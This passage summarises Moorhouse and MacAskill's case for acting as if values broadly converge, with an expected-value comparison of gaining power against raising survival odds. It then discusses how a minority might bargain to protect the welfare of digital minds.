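They recommend acting mainly as if broad convergence were true, because people can do more good if it is. If nobody converges, the best way to promote one's own values is to gain power. On their figures, someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would improve the future by about one part in a million. If many minds converge, the future is worth far more to begin with. Suppose the future would then achieve 10 per cent of its potential if humanity survived. Raising the chance of survival by one part in a hundred thousand would do as much good as the hundredfold gain in power, and they think a dedicated person could do better. MacAskill adds that he would probably care more about what happened on a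 cosmic scale if minds converged.

These are reasons to act on the possibility, but they don't make it more probable. They also don't justify trusting an AI system to correct its own values.

A good future could also come about without everyone agreeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in bargaining, in which a minority with better values trades with people who want other things. If most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds, and protecting it were cheap, the few who did care could pay for it. This would work only if the minority still had something to offer, and if nobody could get better terms by threatening to make the digital minds suffer.
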